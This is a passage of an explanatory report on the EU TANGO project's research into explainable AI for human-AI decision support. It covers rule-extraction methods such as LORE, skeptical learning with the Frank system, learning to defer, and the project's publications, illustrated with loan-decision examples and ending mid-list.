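# The TANGO project's research on explainable AI for decision support

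## What TANGO is and what it has published on explanation

TANGO is a European research project on decisions that people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems make together. Its full title is "It takes two to tango: a synergistic approach to human-machine decision making". The European Union funds it through its research programme, Horizon Europe, under grant 101120763. Horizon Europe also funded an unrelated project called TANGO, on data sharing (grant 101070052), according to XLAB's *TANGO*.

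The project runs from 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2027, according to FBK's *TANGO*, the project page of a research institute in Trento that belongs to the consortium. The University of Trento coordinates the work under the computer scientist Andrea Passerini. The university's *AI*, a press release, lists 21 partner organisations in nine countries at the launch: seven in Italy, four in Serbia, two each in Belgium, Germany and the United Kingdom, and one each in France, Ireland, Spain and Sweden. They included universities, research institutes, a bank (Intesa Sanpaolo), a hospital (University Hospital Heidelberg) and Serbia's Ministry of Family Welfare and Demography. CORDIS's *Human-centric AI decision support systems*, the project's entry in the European Commission's research database, marks the Heidelberg partner's participation as ended and lists a participant in Halle that was not among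 the original partners.

The University of Trento announced that TANGO had secured 8 million euros, while FBK gives the EU contribution as 7,008,798.75 euros, which AIODP's catalogue entry *TANGO* rounds to 7 million. The university did not break down its figure. The difference may be funding from another source for the two British universities, which take part without signing the grant agreement.

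The consortium set itself four trial areas:

- support for women during pregnancy and after birth
- support for surgical teams during operations
- lending, where both loan officers and applicants are meant to benefit
- public policy, where officials design incentives and allocate funds.

The plans have become more specific. In the interview *Beyond the black box*, Passerini (2025) described the lending case as "algorithmic recourse" for mortgages, meaning advice on what applicants could change to get a different decision. The policy case now concerns gender inequality in academia.

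It is less clear how far the trials have got. In March 2025, at the end of the first reporting period, the partners were still preparing methods and collecting data. By November 2025, Angheben and Tavonatti of Afliant, a software company in Trento, were presenting the project's software platform as already in use in pilots in all four areas (*From Bias to Balance*, 2025). However, their live demonstration of an explanation used an example model that classifies wines.

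### One loan decision

One example can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a 20,000-euro loan. The bank runs her details through a predictive model, which recommends refusal, and a loan officer has to decide whether to approve the loan.

The model is a black box if the officer cannot follow how it gets from her details to the recommendation. Deep neural networks, which are behind most recent progress in AI, are black boxes even to specialists. Passerini thinks a fully transparent account of them is unrealistic, but researchers can still identify which parts of an input most influenced a result.

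A local explanation accounts for a single decision, such as the refusal of one person's application. It might be a factual rule, which the applicant's case satisfies, such as "if monthly income is below 2,000 euros and the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse." A counterfactual rule states what would have led to a different result, such as "with the same payment record and an income above 2,000 euros, approve." A global explanation describes how the model treats applicants in general, for instance that income usually counts for more than payment history. This is useful to a regulator who wants to check the whole system, but it may not be enough for an officer to tell an applicant why she was refused.

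Hybrid decision-making is any arrangement in which the officer and the model both contribute to the decision. The officer may see the model's recommendation and then decide. Or the model may decide the clear cases and pass the rest to the officer, which is called learning to defer if the model was trained to do this. In skeptical learning, the officer decides first and the model flags decisions that look inconsistent with earlier ones. The literature on these arrangements is scattered, so *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) surveys it and sorts the arrangements into a taxonomy.

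Now suppose the record of the missed payment is a clerical error. The officer could find this out with one phone call, but accepts the refusal. This is over-reliance, which means following an AI system's advice when it is wrong. Passerini uses the related term automation bias for the tendency to trust a machine blindly, and thinks non-experts are especially prone to it. An explanation could make over-reliance either less or more likely. The factual rule includes the missed payment, so the officer has something definite to check. But the rule also makes the refusal look well founded, so the officer may never call.

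### Explaining and defending a decision

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, TANGO's first official report, covers October 2023 to March 2025. It sets out the project's response to the black-box problem, an "interactive approach to AI transparency". Under this approach, a system should explain and defend its decisions in a continuing exchange with its user, but it need not expose all its internal processes.

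In the loan case, the officer asks why the model recommends refusal and receives the factual rule. The officer replies that the missed payment is an error. The system then has to withdraw the recommendation or give another reason for it, which the officer can also question. No one needs to inspect the model's internal calculations during this exchange.

This approach is practical because some methods can already derive reasons for a decision without examining the model's internals. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) describes one of them, LORE (Local Rule-Based Explanations), which uses only a system's inputs and outputs to produce a decision rule and counterfactual rules. Another argument for the approach is that people need different information. An applicant may want to know only what to change, whereas a risk manager may want to know how often the rule fails. The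 project's stated objective includes systems that can determine what information a particular decision-maker, such as a layperson or an expert, "needs, or does not need".

A system that is good at defending its decisions may also be good at defending wrong ones. Passerini raises this problem about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can give seemingly solid explanations for false answers and lead users to believe them. The stated reason may also not be the one that drove the output. Passerini's example is an image model that appears to recognise wolves but has learned to recognise snow, because the wolves in its training pictures always stood in snow. If a lending model similarly relied on postcode but its explanation cited income, the loan officer could dispute the income reasoning and never discover the problem with postcode. The approach therefore depends on fidelity,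 the share of cases in which the simple explanation gives the same output as the model, and on the user's ability to raise the right objection.

TANGO's first official report mentions early studies from the project suggesting that people trust an AI system's decisions more when those decisions seem deliberate. The studies do not establish that the decisions improved, and a system could gain trust by seeming to deliberate even when it is wrong.

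Two of the project's deliverables have "cognition-aware explanations" in their titles. The phrase means explanations that account for how people think and what a given person needs to know.

- D2.1, "Cognition-aware explanations for HML", concerns interactive machine learning, where a model learns from the corrections its users make. The Commission's database describes its content as the definition, design and development of such explanations.
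- D3.1, "Cognition-aware explanations for DM", concerns hybrid decision-making. Its description promises a "unified explanation-driven" process, in other words one procedure in which explanations steer the exchange between person and machine.

According to the first official report, both deliverables draw on the project's psychological work and fed into the first versions of its algorithms (D2.2 and D3.2). The one-line descriptions state only what was intended, so the results have to be found in the research papers.

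### The publications

The project's results page on CORDIS, *It takes two to tango*, lists papers on explanation alongside work on privacy, moral psychology and recommender systems. The list is a poor basis for counting the project's papers. Several appear twice, including one on customer churn and one on models that decline to decide. Some of these duplicates arise because the database lists the preprint and the publisher's version separately. The page also includes a review by Theissler and colleagues of explanation methods for time series, published in 2022, a year before the project began. A later copy of the list omits the review and most of the duplicates, and adds other papers, including one on L2loRe, a method for explaining why a model declines to decide.

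Some papers acknowledge the grant but are on neither version of the list. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) proposes a way to hand a case to a person when the explanation of the model's output is poor. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) maps the choices that designers of hybrid systems face. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) examines how learning to defer affects the people who receive the deferred cases. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) show people how biased an AI adviser may be. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) is a related study from the same group in Trento, but its link to the grant is unconfirmed.

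In the table, "data only" means researchers ran a method on datasets and measured the output, without anyone using it to make decisions. A simulated user is a program that stands in for a human participant.

| Authors | Year | What is explained or studied | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the CORDIS results page* | | | |
| Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues | 2024 | What an applicant could change to reverse a refusal | People |
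| Mazzoni, Guidotti and Malizia | 2024 | Advice from a model that learns from its user's decisions (Frank) | Simulated users |
| Haffar, Naretto and colleagues | 2024 | Models that several parties train without pooling their data (GLOR-FLEX) | Data only |
| Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues | 2024 | Why a model declines to decide, with fairness as one ground | Data only |
| Punzi, Pellungrini and Giannotti | 2024 | Why a model declines to decide (L2loRe) | Data only |
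| Longa, Azzolin and colleagues | 2024 | Outputs of graph neural networks, which process linked data such as molecules | Data only |
| Azzolin, Longa and colleagues | 2025 | Whether explanations of graph neural networks reflect what the networks use | Data only |
| Tonati, Di Vece and colleagues | 2025 | Predictions that a customer will leave | Data only |
| Russo, Metta and colleagues | 2025 | Image classifications, when time is short | Data only |
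| *Not on the list* | | | |
| *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* | 2025 | Which explanations are too poor to show | Simulated users, and ratings by 175 recruited people |
| Pesenti and colleagues (grant unconfirmed) | 2025 | How the order of right and wrong explanations affects users' corrections | 713 people |
| Turchi and colleagues | 2026 | Design choices in hybrid systems | Not tested (conceptual) |
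| Pesenti and colleagues | 2026 | Effects of deferred cases on human accuracy | Data, and 226 people |
| Daish and colleagues | 2026 | Possible ethnic bias in an AI system's parole advice | 48 people |

Some other papers on the results page instead study models that people can read directly, without a separate explanation. For example, Guidotti and colleagues work on decision trees, and Steinmann and colleagues work on concept bottlenecks. These models first recognise concepts with human names, then use those concepts to make a decision.

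Seven of the nine papers in the table that come from the CORDIS page report tests only on data, not with people. Most of the evidence on human behaviour comes from the newer papers, in settings fairly far from the project's trial areas. Participants judged parole cases, galaxy images, blurred faces and shots at goal in football. Only Esfahani and colleagues set their task in lending, and the loans were fictional. These tasks suit controlled experiments because many people can do them without professional training, but they don't show how a loan officer or a surgeon would respond to the same kind of explanation.

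### Who gets the credit

Some of this work also had other funding. Much of the research on rules and counterfactuals comes from a group in Pisa, at the university, the Scuola Normale Superiore and the National Research Council. The European Research Council also funds that group, through a project called XAI (grant 834756). Six titles on TANGO's English-language list also appear on the XAI project's list in CORDIS, *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*, including Frank, GLOR-FLEX, the paper by Lenders and colleagues, and the 2022 review. Such overlap is ordinary, since one paper can draw on several grants and each project then reports it, but adding the two lists together would count those papers twice.

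The overlap also shows that TANGO inherited part of its approach. The XAI list includes a 2019 paper by Guidotti and colleagues on factual and counterfactual explanations of black boxes, and a 2022 user study by Panigutti and colleagues on how explanations affect people who take advice from clinical AI systems. Both came out before TANGO started.

Newer papers also have mixed funding. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* received support from the Flemish government, KU Leuven and TANGO, whose grant is credited to two of the paper's contributors. A doctoral programme of Britain's Economic and Social Research Council funded Daish, and the EU grant covered part of the work.

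## How a rule is extracted from an opaque model

LORE, the Pisa group's method for extracting rules, is five years older than TANGO. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) presents it as a way to explain single decisions by any model that takes a table of features, such as age and income, and gives one of two outputs. LORE works only from inputs and outputs, so the user must be able to query the model as often as they like and know which values each feature can take.

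The method assumes that the boundary between approvals and refusals is probably simple close to any one applicant, however complicated it is overall. A small decision tree (a flow chart of questions about the features) may then imitate the model well for similar applicants, even if it would do badly for the whole population.

### From one case to a tree

LORE works in five steps:

1. Take the case to explain, x, and record the black box's output for it, b(x).
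2. Generate artificial neighbours, which are made-up cases similar to x.
3. Label each neighbour with the output that the black box gives for it.
4. Train a decision tree on the labelled neighbours.
5. Read the factual rule and the counterfactual rules off the tree.

In step 2, LORE uses a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection, to generate neighbours of x. It starts with many copies of x. In each round it keeps the candidates with the highest scores, swaps feature values between some of them, and replaces other values at random, choosing common values more often than rare ones. Guidotti and colleagues found that the scores levelled off after about ten rounds, and they settled on 1,000 neighbours per case.

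The algorithm runs twice, with a different scoring formula, or fitness function, each time:

fitness₌(z) = I[b(x) = b(z)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[x = z]

fitness≠(z) = I[b(x) ≠ b(z)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[x = z]

Here z is a candidate neighbour, and d(x, z) is its distance from x, on a scale from 0 to 1. The symbol I equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if false. The first term favours candidates with the wanted output, the second favours those close to x, and the third penalises exact copies of x.

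Suppose the black box refuses applicant x, and z lies at a distance of 0.1 from x. If the black box also refuses z, z scores 1.9 on the first function and 0.9 on the second. If it approves z, the scores swap. An exact copy of x scores 1 on the first function and 0 on the second. The first run therefore collects refused applicants who closely resemble x, and the second collects approved ones. Both groups lie near the boundary between the two outputs, where examples are needed to train the tree. A purely random sample might contain very few approvals.

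### One refusal and two ways out

Take a constructed example. A 34-year-old with a Bachelor's degree and an income of 24,000 euros applies for a loan, and the black box refuses. Suppose LORE generates the neighbours and trains a tree with these five paths:

| Path through the tree | Output | Conditions the applicant fails |
|---|---|---|
| Age under 40, income under 30,000, education at most Bachelor's | Deny | 0 |
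| Age under 40, income under 30,000, education Master's or higher | Grant | 1 |
| Age under 40, income 30,000 or more | Grant | 1 |
| Age 40 or over, income under 25,000 | Deny | 1 |
| Age 40 or over, income 25,000 or more | Grant | 2 |

The applicant meets every condition on the top path, so that path is the factual rule: "if age is under 40, income is under 30,000 and education is at most a Bachelor's degree, deny."

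For the counterfactual rules, LORE takes only the paths that end in "grant" and keeps those with the fewest conditions that the applicant fails. This leaves two rules, one granting the loan if the applicant had a Master's degree and the other if their income were at least 30,000 euros. LORE drops the path for people over 40 with higher incomes because it would require two changes. It also turns each remaining rule into a specific case by changing the applicant's details as little as possible, such as the same person with an income of exactly 30,000 euros.

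Counting conditions is a crude way to find the nearest alternative. A 6,000-euro raise and a Master's degree each count as one change, though one may take far longer to get than the other. If the tree had approved everyone over 40, LORE would have offered being over 40 as an equally good suggestion. Guidotti and colleagues recognise that people cannot change their age or race at will, and suggest extending the count with knowledge about the features.

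### Fidelity, precision and coverage

Three measures describe how good such a rule is.

- **Fidelity** here compares the tree with the black box. If they agree on 970 of 1,000 neighbours, fidelity is 97%.
- **Precision** is about one rule: of the neighbours who satisfy it, how many does the rule classify correctly? If 400 neighbours fit the factual rule and the black box refuses 380 of them, precision is 95%.
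- **Coverage** is the share of the cases awaiting explanation that satisfy the rule. If 30 of 200 real applicants do, coverage is 15%.

A rule can be very precise and still apply to almost nobody, so precision and coverage belong together.

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on records about income, criminal risk scores and credit, with three kinds of black box. Average fidelity, measured by the F1 score, was 0.993, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, they calculated it on the same neighbours they had used to train the tree, which makes a high score easier to get. The tree matched the black box on the case being explained 96% of the time.

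The counterfactual cases did much worse. The black box agreed with the tree on only 59% of them on average. The simpler ways of generating neighbours that the researchers tried reached 50% at best. Even at 59%, an applicant who did exactly what the rule suggested might well be refused again. One likely reason is that LORE makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule. The new case then sits right on the tree's boundary, where a small error in the tree can make the suggestion wrong. A bank could catch many of these errors by running the suggested case through the black box before showing it to anyone.

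### Where the method can fail

LORE changes feature values at random, so it can generate neighbours that could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 15 years in the same job. The black box will still give an output for such a case, but its training data may have contained nothing similar, so the output may be close to arbitrary. LORE nevertheless uses the case to train the tree. The fitness functions measure only whether a neighbour is close to x and has the wanted output, not whether it is plausible.

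The neighbours differ from run to run, so the rules can too. Guidotti and colleagues ran LORE ten times on each case and measured the overlap between the features mentioned in the rules, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. For a neural network trained on credit records, LORE averaged 0.69, while Anchors, a competing rule method, averaged 0.53. This measure ignores thresholds, so two rules that differed only in setting the income limit at 30,000 or 36,000 euros would count as identical, even though an applicant earning 33,000 would get opposite advice from them.

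The problem extends beyond LORE. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, gave decision trees the lowest possible score for stability, 1 out of 5. They did not rate LORE, and the scores are their own judgements, based on the literature and on initial ChatGPT estimates that they revised. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) distinguishes stability over repeated runs from what it calls regularity, where similar cases get similar explanations. A bank needs both, because otherwise it could give two applicants with nearly identical files different reasons for its decisions.

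A tree with high fidelity can still give the wrong reason for a decision, as in the earlier example of a lending model that relies on postcode while its explanation cites income. If the neighbours with higher incomes also have the favoured postcodes, a tree that splits on income will agree with the black box as often as one that splits on postcode.

Other tests remove or change features to see which ones matter to the model, but they can give contradictory results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) showed that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure, sufficiency, keeps only the features that the explanation names and checks whether the model's score stays about the same. Another, comprehensiveness, removes those features and checks whether the score drops.

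The sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests can conflict. For example, a model might refuse anyone with a low income or a missed payment, and an applicant might have both. An explanation that names only income passes the sufficiency test, because low income is enough for a refusal, but fails the comprehensiveness test, because the missed payment would still lead to a refusal even if the applicant's income were higher.

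Shanklin and colleagues studied explanations that score or select features. They argue that the choice of test should depend on what the explanation is for. They applied this to a procedure from researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo for choosing the "principal reasons" that US law requires lenders to give refused applicants. The legal setting justified some of the procedure's choices and left others open. The study did not cover rules, but a rule also selects features. By the same logic, a rule meant to help someone reapply should be tested on whether the change it suggests would get them approved, and a rule meant to reveal discrimination on whether it identifies what the refusal depended on.

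*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) cites earlier warnings that removal-based measures can give high scores to explanations that have nothing to do with the model.

Even a surrogate that closely matches a model may leave out what makes the model useful. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) examined simple surrogates of neural networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates had high fidelity but lost the networks' advantage over simpler models, and in several cases they predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. Much of what the networks had learned beyond simpler models was evidently in the small part of their behavior that the surrogates missed. The study did not test decision trees, the surrogates LORE uses, so it suggests a possible weakness in LORE but does not measure it.

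### Preparing explanations in advance

TANGO-funded work has addressed some of these weaknesses, starting with speed and stability. *Explainable AI in Time-Sensitive Scenarios* (Russo, Metta and colleagues, 2025) presents POEM, which explains image classifications when time is short. POEM extends ABELE, an earlier method that applies LORE's approach to images.

A rule about single pixels would mean little, so ABELE compresses each image into a few numbers. It generates neighbours by varying those numbers, and a trained filter rejects the ones that do not resemble real data. ABELE then trains a decision tree, as LORE does. The resulting rules refer to the compressed numbers, which people cannot interpret, so ABELE turns the numbers back into images. The user sees artificial images that get the same label as the original, and similar ones that get a different label.

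All this takes minutes per image. POEM does most of the work beforehand and stores the trees. When a new image arrives, it looks for the nearest stored case that meets three conditions:

- the black box gives both images the same label
- the new image falls within the stored case's neighbourhood
- both images follow the same path through the stored tree.

If no stored case qualifies, POEM falls back on ABELE and saves the result.

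With 5,000 stored explanations, POEM found a match for 96% to 99% of images of digits and clothes, which have ten classes each, and for about 72% of images of letters, which have 26. It cut the average explanation time by 83% to 96.5%. For a neural network that reads handwritten digits, the time fell from 230 seconds to 15. That may be fast enough for a doctor reviewing a scan. But all the averages stayed above ten seconds, which is far too slow for self-driving vehicles or high-frequency trading, two uses that Russo and colleagues mention.

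POEM gives the same image the same stored rule every time, which removes the variation between runs, but the rule can still be wrong. POEM improves on LORE's counterfactuals by checking each one against the black box and adjusting the image until the label changes. Its filter for realism is less reliable. In one published example, the black box labels an artificial image a T-shirt, although it looks like trousers to a person.

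Russo and colleagues also tested POEM's maps of important pixels by deleting those pixels and measuring the change in the classifier's confidence. Confidence fell steeply, but this removal-based test has the weakness described above. The researchers left a user study for future work.

### Merging rules and combining counterfactuals

Federated learning lets several organisations, such as banks, train one model without pooling their customers' records. Explaining that model is harder because nobody holds all the data. *GLOR-FLEX* (Haffar, Naretto and colleagues, 2024) merges local rules, which explain single decisions, into global rules that describe the shared model. This merger has to resolve conflicts between rules. For example, if one bank's rule refuses incomes under 30,000 euros and another's refuses incomes under 36,000, only the second rule refuses an applicant who earns 33,000.

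*Explainable Federated Learning via Global–Local Attribution Alignment* criticises earlier approaches in this field for leaving explanations scattered among the participants, for sending large or sensitive material between them, or for giving up accuracy by replacing the model with a readable one. Rules can be sensitive, since a very specific rule may describe a single customer.

Other TANGO research addresses LORE's crude idea of the nearest alternative. A good counterfactual should be realistic and require few changes, all of which the person can make, but these aims can conflict. In *Ensemble of Counterfactual Explainers*, Guidotti and Ruggieri (2021) had already proposed running several weak explainers, each good at meeting some of these aims, and selecting a varied set of counterfactuals from their results.

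Tonati, Di Vece and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual ensembles for interpretable churn prediction*, applied an ensemble to customers whom a model predicted would leave. A company's analysts can adjust how much weight each quality of a counterfactual gets. One firm might want the cheapest change that would keep a customer, while another prefers the most realistic one. If the company outsources the analysis, the method generates counterfactuals from synthetic data to protect customers' privacy. In tests on standard churn datasets, they found that the ensemble made counterfactuals more consistent, interpretable and useful, with both real and synthetic data. These gains are scores on metrics that don't measure whether the advice would keep customers.

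### Rules that tell a model to abstain

A rule can also help decide whether a model should give an output. Many classifiers abstain when they are uncertain, but this can help some groups more than others. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) presents IFAC, which also abstains when a prediction looks unfair.

IFAC searches the classifier's predictions for rules that link a group to an unfavourable output, without training a surrogate. In one illustration, the classifier predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a Master's degree, but for 40% of other people with the same degree. If a new case falls under such a rule, IFAC compares it with the most similar people in the favoured group and the most similar people outside that group. In the experiments, it used ten from each and flagged the prediction as unfair if the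 two sets' rates of favourable outcomes differed by more than 30 percentage points.

What happens next also depends on the classifier's confidence:

| | Confident | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Looks fair | Keep the prediction | Abstain |
| Looks unfair | Abstain | Reverse the prediction |

The last outcome is the most questionable, because reversing a prediction automatically means that no person reviews the case. Lenders and colleagues reason that a prediction that is both unfair and uncertain is probably wrong. In their main tests, IFAC reversed predictions only when it had no abstentions left.

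The researchers tested IFAC on income and reoffending data, setting it to decide about 80% of cases. On the income data, one type of classifier was 78% accurate when it decided every case, 83% when it abstained only when uncertain, and 80% with IFAC. Although IFAC was less accurate than abstaining only when uncertain, it distributed errors more fairly. Under the uncertainty-only method, the rate at which high earners were wrongly labelled as low earners differed by up to 40 percentage points between groups, with the largest gap between white men and Black women, and IFAC halved that gap. On the reoffending data, the two methods were equally accurate, and IFAC's effect on fairness was smaller.

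The explanations are meant to help the reviewer who takes over the case. In one example, IFAC flags low-income predictions for two Black women in management. The first works part-time, while many of the white men in the comparison work longer hours and have more education, so the reviewer might let the prediction stand. The second works the same hours as the men and has the same education, with no visible reason for a lower income, so the reviewer might overrule it. Lenders and colleagues worked through these cases themselves, without reviewers.

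### What legal experts thought of the explanations

For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed LORE's rules to people. They acknowledge the projects NoBIAS, XAI and FAIR, but not TANGO, so this is related work from Pisa and its partners rather than a TANGO result.

The researchers asked experts on EU data protection law to imagine they were a bank's legal adviser and judge explanations of refused loans. They contacted about thirty people and got nine valid questionnaires and six interviews. Each questionnaire included a general overview of which features mattered to the model, plus two of three kinds of local explanation: LORE's rules, example applicants who would have got the loan (from the DiCE method), and charts of how much each feature contributed (from the SHAP method). Only four of the nine participants judged LORE.

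One of the four experts called the rules "hardly helpful", while another found them clearer than the alternatives. All four thought the presentation was unclear and wanted to know how changes other than the one LORE suggested would affect the outcome. One wrote that it was "too difficult for a random bank consumer". The experts also thought the rules did not sufficiently show the reasons for the decision, and none agreed that the rules would enable a customer to contest it.

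The experts also generally found the other explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The study had too few participants to rank the methods, and it measured opinions, not whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions. But it does show that even a lawyer can find a short rule unclear.

Many of the suggestions concerned presentation, such as adding plain text alongside charts or giving a short answer that users can expand. Some experts wanted a justification showing that the decision was lawful, which no change of format would provide. One interviewee observed that most of the explanations lacked the kinds of argument a person would want to make against a decision.

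## How person and machine question each other's reasons

A rule from LORE gives a loan officer a reason for a refusal, but no way to dispute it. In skeptical learning, the model can flag the officer's decisions as possibly wrong. TANGO's main example is Frank, which Mazzoni, Guidotti and Malizia (2024) present in *A Frank System for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Decision-Making*. Frank is for people who label a long series of cases, such as loan applications.

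Frank's model is a decision tree that updates as new decisions come in. People can read the tree directly, so explaining it does not require a surrogate model.

### Frank's four checks

For each new case, the officer and the model choose a label independently. Frank then applies up to four checks, in this order:

| Check | When it applies | Can the user refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's rules | The case fits a rule that the user's supervisor has written | No, the rule decides the label |
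| Consistency | An earlier case was identical, or differed only in a protected attribute such as sex | No, but the user can change the earlier label instead |
| Skeptical challenge | The model disagrees with the user and its skepticism exceeds a threshold | Yes |
| Group fairness | After every set number of cases | Yes |

Suppose the officer refuses a woman whose file is identical, except for sex, to that of a man approved last month. The officer must either approve her or change the man's label to a refusal. Changing his label makes the records consistent, but it would not undo a loan the bank had already paid out. The rest of the file must match exactly, so a man who earned one euro more would not count as a match.

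If a supervisor's rule or a matching earlier case determines the label, Frank skips the skeptical challenge. The group-fairness check runs separately and compares how often groups such as men and women have received the favourable label. If there is a gap, Frank shows the user some past decisions that contributed to it, with the option to change them.

### When Frank objects

The skeptical challenge depends on this formula:

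skepticism = (model's confidence in its own label × model's track record) − (model's confidence in the user's label × user's track record)

The model has a separate track record for each label. If it has proposed "refuse" 100 times and "refuse" became the final decision in 90 of those cases, its track record for that label is 0.9.

Suppose the officer wants to approve an applicant, but the model is 80% confident in a refusal and 20% confident in an approval. If the model's track record is 0.9 for refusals and the officer's is 0.95 for approvals, skepticism is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.53. This is above the threshold of 0.05 that Mazzoni and colleagues used in their experiments, so Frank would object. With a new officer it would not object, because the officer's track record starts at 1 and the model's at 0, which makes skepticism −0.2.

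The officer can ask for an explanation before answering. Frank can show the tree and the rule that applies to the case, or it can show similar cases, some to which the model gives the same label as it gave this case and others to which it gives the officer's label. The officer can then accept the model's label or keep their own.

The track records measure whose labels prevailed, whether or not those labels were right. If an officer gives in to a wrong objection, the model's track record improves and the officer's gets worse, which makes further objections more likely.

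### What the simulations found

Mazzoni and colleagues tested Frank on 2,000 records from each of three datasets: Adult (income records, standing in for lending), COMPAS (reoffending) and HR (promotions). Five programs played the user in place of real people. One always gave the correct answer according to the dataset, one did so 75% of the time, and one answered at random. The other two were models trained on separate records. The "Bayesian" user relied on statistical frequencies, and the "Similarity" user relied on the most similar known cases.

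The Bayesian and Similarity users could also receive artificial examples and counterexamples as explanations. They accepted Frank's suggestion if they agreed with more than half of these. The table compares this rule with accepting suggestions at random. Joint accuracy is the share of final decisions that match the dataset, and the gender gap is the men's rate of favourable labels minus the women's.

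| Dataset and user | Suggestions accepted (random → explained) | Joint accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, Bayesian | 52% → 94% | 0.79 → 0.77 | 0.08 → 0.03 |
| Adult, Similarity | 50% → 38% | 0.77 → 0.76 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| COMPAS, Bayesian | 50% → 94% | 0.60 → 0.53 | −0.08 → −0.01 |
| COMPAS, Similarity | 50% → 74% | 0.62 → 0.59 | −0.05 → −0.02 |

Mazzoni and colleagues take the higher acceptance rates as confirmation that Frank's explanations are satisfying. This is a generous reading, because the researchers programmed the starting acceptance rate of 50%, so it does not measure how convincing Frank is without explanations. Acceptance then rose because two models gave the same answers on some artificial cases. On COMPAS, where the two answers are about equally common, the Bayesian user ended up barely more accurate than a coin toss. The gender gap almost closed, but a person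 who accepted so many wrong suggestions would be relying on Frank too much.

The perfect expert could lose the most accuracy because, working alone, it scored 1.00 by definition. When it accepted every suggestion, joint accuracy fell to 0.78 on Adult and 0.52 on COMPAS. When it refused every skeptical challenge, joint accuracy still fell to 0.83 and 0.77, mainly because the researchers had it accept some of the group-fairness changes. A bad supervisor rule about prior offences, tested by itself, also cut the expert's accuracy on COMPAS to 0.65.

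Weaker users gained more from Frank. On the HR data, the user who was right 75% of the time reached an accuracy of 0.83 with Frank, even when the user refused every skeptical challenge. However, only 8% of the HR records are promotions, so a user who never promoted anyone would score 0.92.

Accuracy here measures how often decisions match the answers in a heavily biased dataset. Mazzoni and colleagues point out that this is not the same as deciding correctly, so some of the lost accuracy may be acceptable in exchange for less discrimination.

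Simulated users show what happens if someone follows a fixed policy, such as accepting everything, but not which policy people would follow. A real officer might stop reading the explanations after the twentieth objection, or give in because a supervisor will see the record. An objection might also prompt the officer to find a missing document and check for it next time, which none of the simulated users could do.

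### Deciding who decides

Skeptical learning still requires the officer to decide every case, while learning to defer saves effort by letting the model handle some cases alone. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2026) compare the two approaches in *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, the journal version of *AI, Meet Human*. They distinguish systems in which a person only checks the model's outputs, systems that divide cases between person and model, and systems in which each learns from the other. Learning to defer divides cases, while skeptical learning is closer to mutual learning.

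In learning to defer, a model estimates both its own chance of error and the person's. Suppose it has a 30% chance of misreading a photograph of a possible skin cancer. It hands the case to the dermatologist if the dermatologist's chance of error is 10%, but keeps it if that chance is 40%. A simpler method, learning to reject, uses only the model's chance of error, so it would treat both situations alike.

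Learning which cases to defer to a person requires data on that person. Ideally, the dermatologist who will receive the difficult cases has already labelled all the training images, which is expensive. Punzi and colleagues report that when human labels are scarce, it helps to train the classifier first and the deferral rule afterwards, because the classifier can still learn from all the images. Fairness is also a concern, because the person, the classifier and the deferral rule can each introduce bias.

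BRIDGET, which Mazzoni, Pellungrini and Guidotti (2024) propose in *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, switches between the two approaches. It starts with skeptical learning, except that recent decisions count for more in the track records. The model can take over once three conditions hold:

- it has seen more than a set number of cases
- its average track record is above a threshold
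- the user agrees to put it in charge.

From then on, the model decides most cases. For each case, BRIDGET multiplies the model's confidence by its recent track record and calls the user if the result is below a limit. It also calls the user for some of the other cases at random, to guard against over-reliance. If low-confidence calls become too frequent or the track record drops too far, BRIDGET alerts the user, who can take back control.

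In the suggested implementation, the same limit also determines the number of random checks. With a limit of 0.8, the user sees 20% of the cases that pass it, but with a stricter limit of 0.95, only 5%, so a cautious user would get fewer checks. During these checks, the user can also see the model's explanation before deciding, which may make it harder to judge the case independently.

A more basic difficulty is that Mazzoni, Pellungrini and Guidotti assume the model closely imitates the user by the time of the handover, so BRIDGET does not train a separate deferral rule. Such a model will probably have learned the user's mistakes too, whereas deferral is most useful when person and model make different ones. Their paper describes only a design and leaves the comparison with existing deferral systems for later.

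### Explaining a decision to the machine

An officer who overrules Frank gives it a new label but no reason. Some methods let people correct a model's reasons as well. Punzi and colleagues describe one in which the model shows which features it relied on, and the person marks those that should not matter. The system then generates extra training cases in which the irrelevant features vary at random. If a lending model relied on postcode, the system would add copies of the same applicant with different postcodes and the same label.

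In *Talking Back*, Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) ask what else people could tell a model about their own decisions. They suggest several kinds of input:

- **Feature constraints.** The user points to what mattered in a case, such as "salary is large" or "salary above 10,000". The model must then use that feature when it classifies the case.
- **Importance weights.** A doctor might give a high white blood cell count a weight of 0.8, fever 0.4 and the patient's history 0.2, perhaps by moving sliders.
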